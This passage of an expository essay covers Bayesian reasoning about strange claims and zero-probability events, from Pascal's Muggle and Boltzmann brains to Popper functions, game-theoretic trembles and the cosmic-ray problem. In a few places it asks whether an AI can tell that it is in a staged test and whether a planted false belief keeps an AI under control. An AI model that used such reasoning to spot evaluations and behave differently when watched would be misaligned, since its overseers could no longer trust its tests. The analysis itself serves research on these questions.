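So far, the priors have come first and the question has been which events are safe. It is also possible to work backwards, from an experience that would convince someone of a strange claim to the prior she must already give it. Let T be the strange claim, e the experience, and S a skeptical explanation of the experience. She will consider T more probable than S afterwards only if P(T)P(e|T) is greater than P(S)P(e|S), which means that:

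P(T) > P(S)P(e|S) / P(e|T)

Philosophers and forecasters can use this argument from hypothetical updates to test very small probabilities. Suppose a stranger says that he comes from another dimension, and a woman replies that she would believe him if he took her there for a week. To believe him afterwards, she would have to think his story more probable than a week-long hallucination. Say she thinks the chance of having such a hallucination is one in 100 million, and the chance that it would contain this particular trip is one in a million. If his story is true, there is one chance in ten that he would take her. She must then already give his story a probability above 10^-13. If she thinks it less probable than that, she can't consistently say that the trip would convince her.

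In his 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who does insist on a far smaller number. A stranger claims to control the simulation we live in and offers to save a googolplex (10^(10^100)) of lives for five dollars. Anyone who multiplies lives by probabilities should pay, unless she considers the offer almost unimaginably improbable. The offer's complexity doesn't make it improbable enough, because enormous numbers can have very short descriptions. She could instead use a prior that shrinks in proportion to the number of people she could help. Yudkowsky credits the reasoning behind this to Robin Hanson, who observed that only a tiny fraction of people could ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many others.

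With that prior she keeps her five dollars, but she can't believe that the stranger will save a googolplex of people even after he tears open the sky. To change her mind, he would need evidence that is a googolplex times as likely if he is honest as if he isn't. She can't get such evidence, because the chance that her neurons have rearranged themselves to fake it is greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could provide a likelihood ratio of at most 10^(10^26) to one, assuming a megabit per second and an error rate of at least one in a trillion for each bit. (Those assumptions give only about 10^(4 × 10^16) to one, which strengthens his point.) Under the same prior, a physicist would have to reject a simple theory of dark energy that fitted every observation, if the theory implied that our descendants could support a googolplex of people.

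The stranger then tries the argument from hypothetical updates. Yudkowsky admits that he would take the stranger seriously if the sky opened. Since that evidence could not be stronger than 10^(10^26) to one, the stranger says, Yudkowsky must already give the claim a probability of at least 10^-(10^26). That probability, multiplied by a large enough number of lives, would easily justify paying.

Yudkowsky refuses, because if the sky opened, he would not only update on it but also conclude that his original prior had been a mistake. People cannot work out everything that follows from their beliefs, so it makes sense for them to correct a prior when events show that something was wrong with it. But the stranger has to actually produce the evidence, since imagining it shows no mistake. Yudkowsky concedes that this is incoherent by the strict rules of probability, but thinks it acceptable for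 a reasoner with limited computing power.

The refusal is sensible for people, but it has a drawback. Suppose an agent gives the torn sky one chance in a trillion, and expects that seeing it would leave it half convinced of the stranger's claim. If it thinks that reaction would be correct, it should already give the claim about one chance in two trillion, because its present confidence should equal the confidence it expects to have later, on average. It can keep a much lower prior only by treating its future reaction as an error or by accepting that its beliefs are inconsistent. An AI that simply conditions doesn't have the second option. Yudkowsky wants an AI to reconsider its priors after such a shock, but admits he has not specified how and calls the problem wide open.

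### Boltzmann brains

In the examples above, the skeptical hypothesis had a low prior and became probable only after a surprising event. Some theories in cosmology seem to make a skeptical hypothesis probable before anything surprising has happened. In statistical mechanics, particles in thermal equilibrium occasionally fall into an orderly arrangement by chance. Given enough time, one of these arrangements will be a working brain with false memories of an entire life. Physicists call it a Boltzmann brain, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped found the field.

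*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) estimates how often Boltzmann brains would form in the cold, nearly empty universe of the far future. Assuming that a brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, Carroll gets a rate of about e^-(10^66), which is so small that the unit of time hardly matters. A universe only as old as ours is now would contain practically no Boltzmann brains. But a universe that lasted e^(10^122) seconds would contain about e^(10^122) of them, since subtracting 10^66 from 10^122 barely changes it. Carroll's most generous count of ordinary observers is 10^124, so almost everyone with exactly your present memories and sensations would then be a Boltzmann brain.

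The safe lower bound relies on this same comparison. A Boltzmann brain is extremely improbable at any given place and time, but enough opportunities would more than make up for that. It is unclear whether our universe offers that many. Carroll thinks the standard cosmological model arguably does, and also describes ways it might not.

Looking around doesn't help an observer rule out being a chance fluctuation. Carroll imagines a scientist who argues that if she were one, the orderly world around her would vanish. She looks through her radio telescope a second time and finds everything still in place. Her colleague replies that most observers who remember checking twice would also be fluctuations, formed with that memory.

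Carroll replies that the hypothesis undermines itself. People believe in these cosmological theories because of observations they remember and physics they have learned. If they are Boltzmann brains, those memories formed at random and give them no reason to believe the theories. So nobody can accept such a theory and have good grounds for it. Carroll calls theories like this cognitively unstable and recommends giving them a prior of zero or very close to it.

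Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, explain the circularity in more detail. To learn the laws of physics, people need reliable records of the past. If their records are reliable, then the past was as orderly as it seems and they are not Boltzmann brains. If their records aren't reliable, they have no reason to believe the laws that predict Boltzmann brains. Rovelli and Wolpert compare the standard argument to convicting a man on one security video while ignoring a second that clears him. They add that refuting this argument does not show that the Boltzmann brain hypothesis is false. Without some assumption about records, no data could confirm or refute the hypothesis, so its probability depends entirely on the prior.

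Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, argues that ordinary likelihoods are enough to count against theories dominated by Boltzmann brains. Most possible experiences are jumbled, and a Boltzmann brain could have any possible experience. Suppose there are a trillion jumbled experiences for every orderly one. A theory without Boltzmann brains puts all its probability on orderly experiences, while a theory dominated by them spreads its probability over all experiences. An orderly experience is then about a trillion times as likely on the first theory. Rigging failed to explain a mixed sequence of coin flips for the same reason.

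But Page's likelihoods treat us as a random draw from all the experiences in the universe, and Carroll objects to this kind of reasoning. Suppose biologists decide there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in Jupiter's atmosphere. If they exist, a randomly chosen observer in the solar system would almost certainly be one of them, and we are not. By this reasoning, we could be more than 99 percent sure that Jupiter is uninhabited without looking. Carroll prefers to compare us only with observers who have exactly our data, and then Page's advantage disappears. Page's method also doesn't help if a theory that predicts vast numbers of Boltzmann brains is true, since most of the observers with orderly experiences like ours would still be Boltzmann brains.

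### Does a self-undermining hypothesis deserve a prior of zero?

Carroll's proposal would be very useful if it worked, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero adds nothing to the safe lower bound. Elga (2024) argues in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* that it leads to strange results. Suppose people learn to create vast numbers of deceived minds in computers, and build a machine that will do so only if a nuclear war starts. Anyone who gives a negligible prior to worlds full of deceived minds must then expect either that every attempt to build the machine will mysteriously fail, or that there will never be a nuclear war. Building the machine would therefore seem to be an excellent way to prevent nuclear war. Carroll could instead rule out every world in which such minds might come to exist, but that excludes many worlds in which nobody is deceived. Elga considers this worry far from decisive,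 but it is hard to see which version Carroll should choose.

Elga next uses an example to challenge the idea that self-undermining beliefs are unstable at all. A woman swallows a pill before reading the label on the bottle. The label then seems to say that the pill is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If she believes the label, she can't trust her reading of it, so it seems she can't reach any stable conclusion.

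In fact she can. Suppose one bottle in 1,000 contains Labelscramble, all bottles are accurately labeled, the drug always works, and a sober person has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing random text. If the bottle holds some other pill, the woman can only see the word "Labelscramble" by hallucinating it. Random text is very unlikely to spell out that word, but this is equally true whether or not she has taken the drug, so it doesn't affect her odds. Her odds change because she is a million times as likely to see random text if she has taken it. They rise from 1 to 999 to about 1,000 to 1 that she has taken Labelscramble, and they stay there. She doesn't need to trust the label to conclude this, only to know when experiences like this one tend to happen.

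Evidence can therefore support a hypothesis that makes the same evidence unreliable. But the woman reached such a definite answer because she considered only one thing that could be wrong. If the bottle might also have the wrong label, or the drug might not work as advertised, she should conclude only that something is wrong. Elga thinks this is closer to the Boltzmann brain case. Someone who follows the cosmological argument shouldn't become confident that she is a Boltzmann brain, but might instead spread her confidence over hallucinations, simulations, mistaken physics and vast conspiracies, which is almost as alarming.

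Elga proposes a rule, which he calls bracketing, for working out how far she should go. When an agent has reason to doubt one of its faculties, it should go back to the probabilities it would have without relying on that faculty. It should then condition on the faculty having produced its output, without assuming that the output is true. People do the same when they suspect someone of lying and consider why he made a claim instead of taking his word for it.

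In one of Elga's examples, a traveler tosses a coin to choose between two routes to a city. Of those who take route A, 30 percent arrive with a false memory of route B. The traveler remembers taking route B. If she sets that memory aside, each route has a probability of one half. She would be certain to have the memory if she took route B and would have a 30 percent chance of having it if she took route A, so her probability for route B should be 0.5/0.65, or about 77 percent. She can still trust her memory of what she sang along the way, because nothing has cast doubt on it.

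Bracketing works well here because the traveler sets aside one memory and keeps everything else. A person who suspects she is a Boltzmann brain has to set aside nearly all her memories and all of science. Elga doubts that anyone could say what her probabilities would then be. His answer to what bracketing implies about Boltzmann brains is "I have no idea, and maybe nothing." He tentatively concludes that appeals to instability do not solve the problem.

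Two papers suggest that this question will stay open for some time. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the problem comes from people's priors and has little to do with cosmology. Without a preference for some patterns over others, any observer would have to conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain, even in a universe that contains none. With a universal prior, which favors whatever a short computer program could generate, even observers who know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains would consider themselves ordinary. In *Realism about the external world* (2026), McQueen and Müller disagree over a related proposal. Müller holds that a person is fundamentally a pattern with no location in any physical world, so she cannot predict what will happen to her next by counting her copies in the universe. McQueen, who believes in an external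 world, objects to this solution, and they leave readers to decide.

The case for a prior of exactly zero is therefore weak. A very low prior is easier to defend, and is enough to keep a hypothesis below the safe lower bound as long as the hypothesis doesn't make E too likely. Besides, most of the hypotheses that would trouble the designer with the wire don't undermine themselves. An AI that suspects a swapped wire, a stuck device or a staged test can still trust its physics and most of its memories, so Carroll's argument gives no reason to dismiss its suspicion.

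### How little anyone knows about the priors

Engineers can estimate how often random-bit devices get stuck by testing a few million of them. An agent's own state of mind is much harder to assess this way. A survey could measure how many people have hallucinated in the past year, but an agent would need to know how many moments as orderly as the present one are hallucinations, and how often hallucinations contain something like E. Dreams make up far more than one millionth of human experience. Few dreams include a long afternoon of consistent instrument readings, but it is hard to say how few.

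For simulations, we don't even have a rough frequency. Carroll estimates that there are between 10^11 and 10^124 ordinary observers, and notes that the right figure depends on one's view of conscious beings in computer simulations. A person's probability of being in a simulation depends on the same unsettled questions, and on whether counting observers is a sensible way to set priors at all.

This ignorance directly affects the bound. Suppose two designers agree that a deceived agent would encounter E one time in 100, but one gives deception a prior of one in 10,000 and the other gives it one in a trillion. Each designer's safe lower bound is about equal to their prior, and they could go years without finding an observation that settles the disagreement. The cautious choice is to use the highest prior that seems at all reasonable, and to pick an event with a probability of perhaps one in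 1,000.

Even then, the priors that matter are the AI's own, which the designer may not know. An AI that developers have tested many thousands of times has good reason to assign a probability far above one in a million that it is being tested again.

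## What can an agent believe after an event it gave probability zero?

The events in the last section had very low but nonzero probabilities, so conditioning on them always gave an answer. An agent can also give an event a probability of exactly zero. It may have become certain that the event didn't happen, its model of the world may leave the event out, or a designer may have set the probability to zero on purpose.

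If E is impossible on the ordinary hypothesis but possible on a skeptical one, conditioning still works and moves all the probability to the skeptical hypotheses. If E has probability zero on every hypothesis the agent considers, the ratio formula for P(A|E) gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined, because P(A and E) can't be larger than P(E). In the wire example, this would happen if the engineer thought that neither a sound wire nor a swapped one could fail. Conditioning on a failure would remove the two rows of the table where the signal passes and leave two rows of zeros, which can't be rescaled to sum to one.

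### Conditional probabilities that need no ratio

Writers on probability have typically treated the ratio formula as the definition of conditional probability, as Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities*. On that view, P(A|E) has no value when P(E) is zero. Hájek (2003) argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that this can't be right, because some of these conditional probabilities have obvious values.

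Suppose a gambler learns that a die landed on an odd number, and conditions on it. Her probability that it landed on an even number is now zero. But the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is one. She can also say that a separate fair coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, given that the die landed even. The ratio formula yields neither value, because it would require dividing by zero.

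Hájek's other examples involve continuous quantities. Suppose someone picks a point at random on the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth. The equator has no area, so the probability of picking a point on it is zero. But given that the point is on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere seems to be one half.

A defender of the ratio formula could replace the equator with a thin strip, calculate the ratio, and let the strip shrink. If the strip has the same width all the way around, the answer is one half. But a strip that is always twice as wide in the west also shrinks to the equator, and it gives two thirds. The defender needs a reason to prefer the uniform strip, and the ratio formula doesn't provide one. Shrinking also doesn't help with the die, because there are no thin strips around its even numbers.

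Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its standard axioms in 1933, also developed a more elaborate method that conditions on the outcome of a whole experiment. Hájek accepts that this method gives one half for the equator, but he thinks it fails elsewhere, because a conditional probability can be clear even when the unconditional probabilities are missing. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is one half, although nobody has said who Joe is or how likely he is to toss it.

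Even an agent who knows all the unconditional probabilities may not be able to work out what to believe after an event of probability zero. Pruss (2011) compares two random numbers with the same unconditional probabilities, one of which can never be exactly 1/2. Given that the result is either 1/2 or 3/4, the probability of 1/2 is intuitively one half for the ordinary number and zero for the restricted one.

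These examples are good evidence that an agent can have sensible beliefs conditional on an event of probability zero. But in each example, the answer follows from logic, symmetry or independence. If an engineer was certain that a signal would get through and it didn't, she couldn't use any of these to work out whether noise or sabotage stopped it.

### Popper functions and conditional probability systems

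Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion. An unconditional probability is then just a probability conditional on something certain. Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti worked out this idea formally in the 1930s. Their successors call the result a conditional probability system or, if it meets some further requirements about which conditions it allows, a Popper function. It assigns a value to P(A|B) directly, even where P(B) is zero. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives three rules that it must satisfy:

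- P(B|B) = 1.
- If two events can't both happen, the probability of one or the other given B is the sum of their probabilities given B.
- If V is part of X and X is part of U, then P(V|U) = P(V|X) × P(X|U).

The last rule is the ratio formula rewritten without division. Suppose an agent distinguishes three states: the signal passes, random noise stops it, or a saboteur stops it. The agent is certain that the signal will pass. The table gives two sets of beliefs that the rules allow the agent to have if the signal does not pass.

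| | Signal passes | Noise stops it | Saboteur stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Given a stopped signal, first version | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Given a stopped signal, second version | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Both versions satisfy the rules. The last rule requires the original probability of noise to equal its probability given a stopped signal, multiplied by the original probability of a stopped signal. This comes to 0 = 0.9 × 0 in the first version and 0 = 0.001 × 0 in the second. Any other probability in place of 0.9 or 0.001 would also satisfy this rule.

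The same freedom exists in general. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, shows that anyone can combine the part of one Popper function that covers conditions of positive probability with the part of another that covers conditions of probability zero, and the result is a valid Popper function. He calls it a "frankenfunction" and considers the disconnection between the two parts a problem. It is a problem for an agent deciding what to believe, because the agent can't use its earlier probabilities to compare noise with sabotage if both were zero, as it could if both were positive, however small.

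The rules do require an agent's conditional probabilities to be consistent with one another. Suppose that, conditional on a stopped signal, an agent assigns probability 0.6 to noise, 0.3 to sabotage and 0.1 to a flood. If it then learns that there was no flood, it must raise its probability for noise to two thirds.

Halpern describes a related approach, in which an agent keeps a ranked list of hypotheses. It uses the top one until something happens that this hypothesis gave probability zero, then moves to the next one that allows it. The designer with the wire could rank noise above sabotage, so that the AI would attribute a hypothetical failure to noise. But he would be choosing the answer by hand, and the AI would also use his ranking if a wire really failed. It would then keep blaming noise for as long as noise could account for what it saw.

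### Should anything possible have probability zero?

An agent could avoid these problems by never giving probability zero to anything possible, a requirement philosophers call regularity. In *Humility and Complexity*, Greco (2025) reviews the arguments for regularity before rejecting it as a model of human open-mindedness. David Lewis argued that someone who initially gives a claim probability zero and learns by conditioning will never believe it, whatever the evidence. David Christensen argued from human error that even if he had never made a mistake balancing his checkbook, he could not be certain that he hadn't just made one. Sean Carroll has also written that no degree of belief should reach zero or one, which is hard to reconcile with his willingness to consider a zero prior for theories full of Boltzmann brains.

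Regularity conflicts with conditioning, because an agent that conditions on E then gives probability zero to E being false. Lewis therefore required regularity only of an agent's initial beliefs. Greco finds this restriction hard to justify, since an agent can become certain of something by mistake and need to correct the mistake later. Jeffrey's weighted average avoids the conflict as long as the agent never becomes certain of what it observed.

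Infinite sets of possibilities cause another difficulty. If an infinitely fine dart lands somewhere between 0 and 1, at most ten points can each have a probability of at least one in ten, at most a hundred can each have at least one in a hundred, and so on. Continuing this way would list every point with a positive probability. But the interval contains more points than even an infinite list can hold, so most of them must have probability zero.

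Defenders of regularity reply with infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Each point could then have an infinitesimal probability, and the ratio formula would work again. Hájek objects that nobody can say which infinitesimal they mean, because many number systems contain infinitesimals and there is no way to single out one system. He adds that if rationality requires regularity, an omniscient God is irrational, since such a God is certain which world is actual.

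Greco sets infinity aside and objects that regularity requires too much computation. In 1990 the computer scientist George Cooper proved that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large problem. Fast approximations exist, but regularity makes the problem enormous because the agent has to keep track of so many coherent possibilities. A poker player considers which of the 52 standard cards her opponent might hold. She could imagine him holding a "countess of clovers", but her model leaves that card out and so gives it probability zero. The statistician Leonard Savage called a simplified model like hers a small world, and thought that people could not make decisions without one.

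If she reserved 1 percent for "something else", she would need to say how much she expects to win if something else is true, and what evidence she would then expect. Using the model, she would also still be certain of things that could turn out otherwise. For example, she might be certain that calling a bluff always wins the pot, although a furious opponent could shoot her instead. Greco thinks she would do better to be ready to discard the model when she can no longer use it to make sense of what she sees. He admits that this is vague, because nobody has a good account of how people choose such models or when they should replace them.

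Regularity takes memory and time, which are limited for machines too. Even an agent that satisfied it could still reach strange conclusions. The engineer's original beliefs about the wire were regular, but conditioning on a failure still left her nearly certain that somebody had swapped the wire.

### An agent that can never believe Kennedy was assassinated

Armstrong's agent that gives probability zero to Kennedy's assassination is the stubborn believer Lewis warned about. But the agent can still use the ratio formula to condition on the evidence of the shooting, because that evidence has positive probability under other explanations.

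The agent does the most harm before the shooting, when it is certain that nothing can happen to Kennedy. If it had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service home. After the shooting, it believes that a vast conspiracy has faked the evidence. It must also treat the rival conspiracy theories as part of the deception, because all of them involve somebody killing Kennedy.

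The agent then investigates, but nobody confesses and every new document supports the official story. It still believes in the conspiracy, but now thinks the conspirators are extremely thorough. It therefore expects the next document to support the official story too, and its predictions start to resemble everyone else's.

Eventually the agent may stop believing in a conspiracy. Armstrong suggests that it might decide that Oswald fired and missed, and that the president's head exploded at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. This is extremely improbable, but it doesn't require thousands of people to keep a secret. Suppose the agent initially considers a conspiracy 10^24 times as probable as this coincidence, and that each investigation has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a conspiracy if there was one. Each failure multiplies the odds of a conspiracy by 0.9, so after about 525 failures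 the two explanations are equally probable.

A single miracle might lead the agent to expect more of them. When it looks for others and finds none, it concludes that the miracle was unrepeatable and left no physical trace. It then expects almost exactly what an ordinary person does. It would still say that Oswald was innocent of murder, but it would guard the next president normally.

The agent might instead conclude that the conspirators never make mistakes, if it found this more probable than a miracle. Its predictions about the evidence would hardly change, since it would expect a perfect conspiracy or an undetectable miracle to leave the same evidence as a real assassination. Its actions could still differ, because an agent that believes in a perfect conspiracy may still fear the conspirators.

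Lewis is therefore right that the agent never changes its mind, but wrong if he means that evidence has no effect on it. A designer who hopes to permanently control an AI with one false belief should expect the effect to wear off. How quickly this happens depends on how much the AI investigates and what other explanations it has. Until then, it may act on its strangest beliefs, as the security chief in Dallas did.

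### Moves that should never happen

Game theorists regularly deal with events of probability zero. In an equilibrium, each player correctly expects the others' strategies and plays a best response to them, and some moves have probability zero. But whether a player wants to make such a move depends on how the others would respond, and their response depends on what they would believe after seeing it.

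Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, illustrates this with a firm deciding whether to enter a market. The firm is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the incumbent, the company already in the market, can't tell which. If the firm enters, the incumbent can share the market and earn 50, or start a price war and earn nothing against a strong firm and very little, say 1, against a weak one. The firm gains from entering if the incumbent shares the market and loses if there is a price war.

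In one equilibrium, the incumbent plans to fight and the firm stays out. Fighting would be foolish, but the incumbent never has to do it because the firm never enters. To exclude equilibria like this, Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, required each strategy to remain a best response even if the other players occasionally make the wrong move, as if their hands had trembled. If the firm sometimes enters by accident, the incumbent must sometimes fight, which earns it at most 1 instead of 50, so planning to fight is no longer a best response. Selten proved that every finite game in which players forget nothing has at least one equilibrium that meets this requirement.

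The test is less decisive if fighting a weak firm earns the incumbent 60. Suppose again that both types of firm stay out because they expect a fight. If one entered anyway, the incumbent would need to know how likely the entrant was to be strong. Bayes' rule doesn't determine this probability, since entry had probability zero. If the incumbent believes the entrant is strong with probability 0.5, fighting is worth 30 on average, and it prefers to share. If it believes the probability is only 0.1, fighting is worth 54, and it prefers to fight, as it does whenever the probability is below one sixth.

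Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require an equilibrium to include the players' beliefs at every point where they might have to move, even points the equilibrium gives probability zero. These beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs Bayes' rule would give if every move had positive probability, as those probabilities approach the ones the equilibrium prescribes.

Suppose a strong firm enters by mistake with probability ε, and a weak one with probability kε. Since the two types are equally common, the probability that a firm which enters is strong is:

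P(strong|enter) = ε / (ε + kε) = 1 / (1 + k)

The ε cancels, so the belief stays the same however rare mistakes become. If both types are equally prone to mistakes, k is 1, the belief is 0.5, and the incumbent shares, so the equilibrium in which both types stay out fails. If weak firms make the mistake nine times as often, the belief is 0.1 and the equilibrium survives. Kreps and Wilson's condition allows either belief, since it requires only that some pattern of mistakes leads to it. Rasmusen sees no reason why weak firms would be so much more prone to mistakes, and calls that equilibrium implausible.

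The limiting beliefs can meet Kreps and Wilson's condition even though no single conjecture about the other players' strategies explains them. Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed this in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, contrary to Kreps and Wilson's claim that such a conjecture always exists.

Theorists have suggested further principles for choosing these beliefs, and Rasmusen shows that different principles can lead to very different beliefs. In one of his games, 90 percent of students hate economics and 10 percent love it. In one possible equilibrium, nobody applies to the PhD program because the university would reject anyone who did. If an application arrives, the university might assume that all students are equally likely to apply by mistake, so the applicant has a 90 percent chance of hating economics. It might instead reason that a student who hates economics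 could never gain by applying, so the applicant must love it. Or it might assume that nobody who loves economics would apply when rejection was certain, so the applicant must hate it.

Rasmusen's alternative is to put a realistic cause of the surprising move into the model. If a few students love economics and enjoy filling in forms, they will always apply, so applying has positive probability and Bayes' rule works. These students can easily outnumber those who apply by accident. In the same way, a skeptical hypothesis becomes the more likely explanation of a freak event when it gives the event an ordinary cause. Modeling surprises as trembles leads to a different belief because it treats them all as mistakes.

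### Replacing a causal model that has failed

In games, the theorist chooses the beliefs that follow a surprise. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, ask what happens to an agent that keeps acting, observing the results and revising its beliefs about cause and effect. The agent assigns probabilities to a set of causal models, and has a conditional probability system that determines what it will believe if it observes something none of its current models can explain. Halpern and colleagues treat this system as a description of how the agent would react, and don't assume the agent is aware of it.

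One of their examples is the story of a British governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. His model predicted fewer snakes, but people bred cobras for the money, many escaped, and the snake population grew. The governor had given this outcome probability zero, so he abandoned his model, adopted one that included breeding, and withdrew the bounty.

In the formal version, he learns the right lesson because Halpern and colleagues chose a fallback belief that leads him to it. With another conditional probability system, he could have concluded that a rival was smuggling in cobras. The rules for such systems allow either conclusion, just as they allowed any division between noise and sabotage.

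Both results concern a steady state, in which the agent's best action produces nothing that changes its beliefs, so it keeps taking that action. Both assume that outside conditions never vary. In a steady state, the agent's action also has the best immediate payoff, judged by the agent's own beliefs. Since the action teaches it nothing, the agent would switch if it expected a higher immediate payoff from another action.

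The other result is that if the conditional probability system covers the true model, the agent always reaches a steady state eventually, even if it gave that model probability zero at first. This is because each change of belief rules out at least one model for good, and there are only finitely many models. But an agent can reach a steady state without having found the truth.

If outside conditions vary at random, neither result holds. One of their examples amounts to an agent choosing between two levers that each pay out half the time. The agent considers only two models. On one, the right lever pays 75 percent of the time and the left 50 percent, and the other reverses these figures. While the agent pulls the right lever, it wins about half the time, which is evidence for the model on which the left lever is better. Eight wins in sixteen pulls multiply the odds of that model by about ten.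 The agent then switches to the left lever, wins half the time again, starts to favor the right, and keeps switching forever.

The agent with the levers never uses its fallback beliefs, because both of its models allow every sequence of wins and losses. It keeps those models even as its evidence becomes astronomically improbable on both, whereas the governor abandoned his model after a single observation that the model ruled out. Jaynes's dead hypotheses could become plausible again because they had small positive priors, but a model with probability zero can gain probability only after the agent observes something that its current models rule out completely.

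An agent can also avoid surprises through its own choices. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun will not rise without it. The sun rises every day, as the tribe expects. Skipping the ritual once would show that the belief is false, but the tribe is certain of it and sees nothing to gain from testing it.

Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its models are incomplete. It assigns each action some probability of producing a surprise and assigns a value to being surprised, without knowing what the surprise would be. They note that this matters only when the agent expects little from the familiar options. For example, a tribe that is happy with its sunrises would probably continue the ritual.

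## What goes wrong when an agent conditions on an action it almost never takes?

Any agent can fail to learn what an untried action would do, like the tribe that never skips its ritual. If the agent also evaluates actions by conditioning on them, it has to infer why it would take an action it almost never takes, and the most likely explanation may be that it has malfunctioned.

### Evidential decision theory

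Evidential decision theory values an action by the expected outcome conditional on taking it. If action a could lead to outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, and U gives the utility of each outcome, the value of a is:

V(a) = P(o₁|a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂|a) × U(o₂) + …

The agent calculates this for each action and takes the one with the highest value. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision* derives the formula from a more general principle, that the desirability of a claim is a weighted average of the desirability of the ways it could be true. Even causal decision theorists, who value an action by what it would cause, tend to accept this principle. They agree that the formula measures how welcome the news of an action would be, but they don't think an agent should use it to choose actions.

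Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate the difference between learning that someone took an action and asking what would have happened if she had taken it. In their example, a woman can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she picked up the $1 bill, we should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000 each. But if she had picked up the $1 bill in her actual situation, with no strange man around, she would just have been $99 poorer.

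The formula conditions on the action, so P(a) has to be above zero. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the convention that the agent doesn't consider actions of probability zero. An agent that is certain it will take $1 therefore never considers taking $100, so it takes the $1 and its prediction comes true. They credit the general point to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who noted in 1977 that an agent with priors this extreme could do anything, whatever it knows about the world.

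The usual defense is that no sensible agent is completely certain of what it will do. A cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, could always strike its circuits and make it take the $100, so the agent gives that action a tiny positive probability and the formula works again.

### The cosmic-ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares designed an example to show that this defense fails. An agent must choose between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it take the option it would otherwise have rejected. If it learns that this has happened, it must pay $1,000 for a check-up.

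Suppose the agent nearly always takes the $1. When it considers taking the $100, it concludes that a ray must have struck, since hardly anything else would make it do that. A ray strike would cost it $1,000, so it values taking the $100 at about −$900 and takes the $1. Because it keeps choosing this way, its belief that it only takes the $100 when a ray strikes remains true.

The agent has no false beliefs. The skeptical hypothesis here is that the agent has malfunctioned, and this is the best explanation of the event "I take $100". But if the agent simply took the $100, there would be no ray or bill.

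The example seems to have first appeared in a 2014 technical report that became Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). In that version, an agent is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking the best action, it would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so it may decide that the inferior action is better. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that division by zero is only part of the problem. Even when the conditional probabilities exist, they reflect what could cause the agent to take the action, which is irrelevant to what would happen if it did.

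### How rarely must the agent take the $100?

The agent can't get stuck in this way unless it is extremely sure of itself. Let q be the probability that it takes the $100 deliberately, and f the probability that a fault makes it do so. Then:

P(fault|takes $100) = f / (q + f)

V($100) = 100 − 1,000 × f / (q + f)

Taking the $1 is worth almost exactly $1, because a ray could cause that choice only by reversing a decision to take the $100, and the agent rarely makes that decision. Taking the $100 is therefore better if f / (q + f) is below 0.099, which means q is more than about 9.1 times f. An agent that deliberately takes the $100 less than about 9.1 times as often as faults make it do so will keep taking the $1.

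This is the same safe lower bound as before, with d at 9.9 percent. The payoffs determine d here, whereas the designer with the wire could choose it. The table assumes that faults cause the choice one time in a billion.

| Probability of taking $100 deliberately | Probability of a fault, given that it takes $100 | Value of taking $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −$900 |
| 1 in a billion | 50% | −$400 |
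| 9.1 in a billion | 9.9% | $1 |
| 100 in a billion | 1% | $90 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | $99 |

An agent that sees even a one-in-a-million chance of deliberately taking the $100 will therefore take it. Once it realizes this, it will expect to take the $100 nearly every time. It will then be suspicious of taking the $1 and value that choice at about −$999. Both habits are self-confirming, but the bad habit of taking the $1 lasts only if the agent is almost certain that it will continue.

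The agent gets stuck much more easily when the fault is more expensive. If the check-up costs C dollars, the agent stays stuck whenever q is below (C/99 − 1) × f. If the check-up costs $1 billion and the fault rate is the same, the agent would have to take the $100 deliberately about 1 percent of the time to escape. An AI that associates its own malfunction with some catastrophe could therefore get stuck even while it is fairly unsure of what it will do.

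The forum post *Decisions are not about changing the world* objects that the puzzle disappears once the agent compares the things it could try to do. If a ray reverses either choice with probability p, trying for the $100 is worth 100 − 1,099p dollars on average, and trying for the $1 is worth 1 − 901p. Trying for the $100 is therefore better whenever p is below one half.

This calculation is correct, and an agent that conditions on its attempts will get the right answer as long as faults only interfere after it has decided. But a ray could also corrupt the decision itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent that almost always takes the left path. A ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but it would then be insane, with many other bad consequences. If the agent keeps going left for that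 reason, it is making the same mistake. Conditioning on attempts doesn't help here, because only a damaged agent would attempt to go right.

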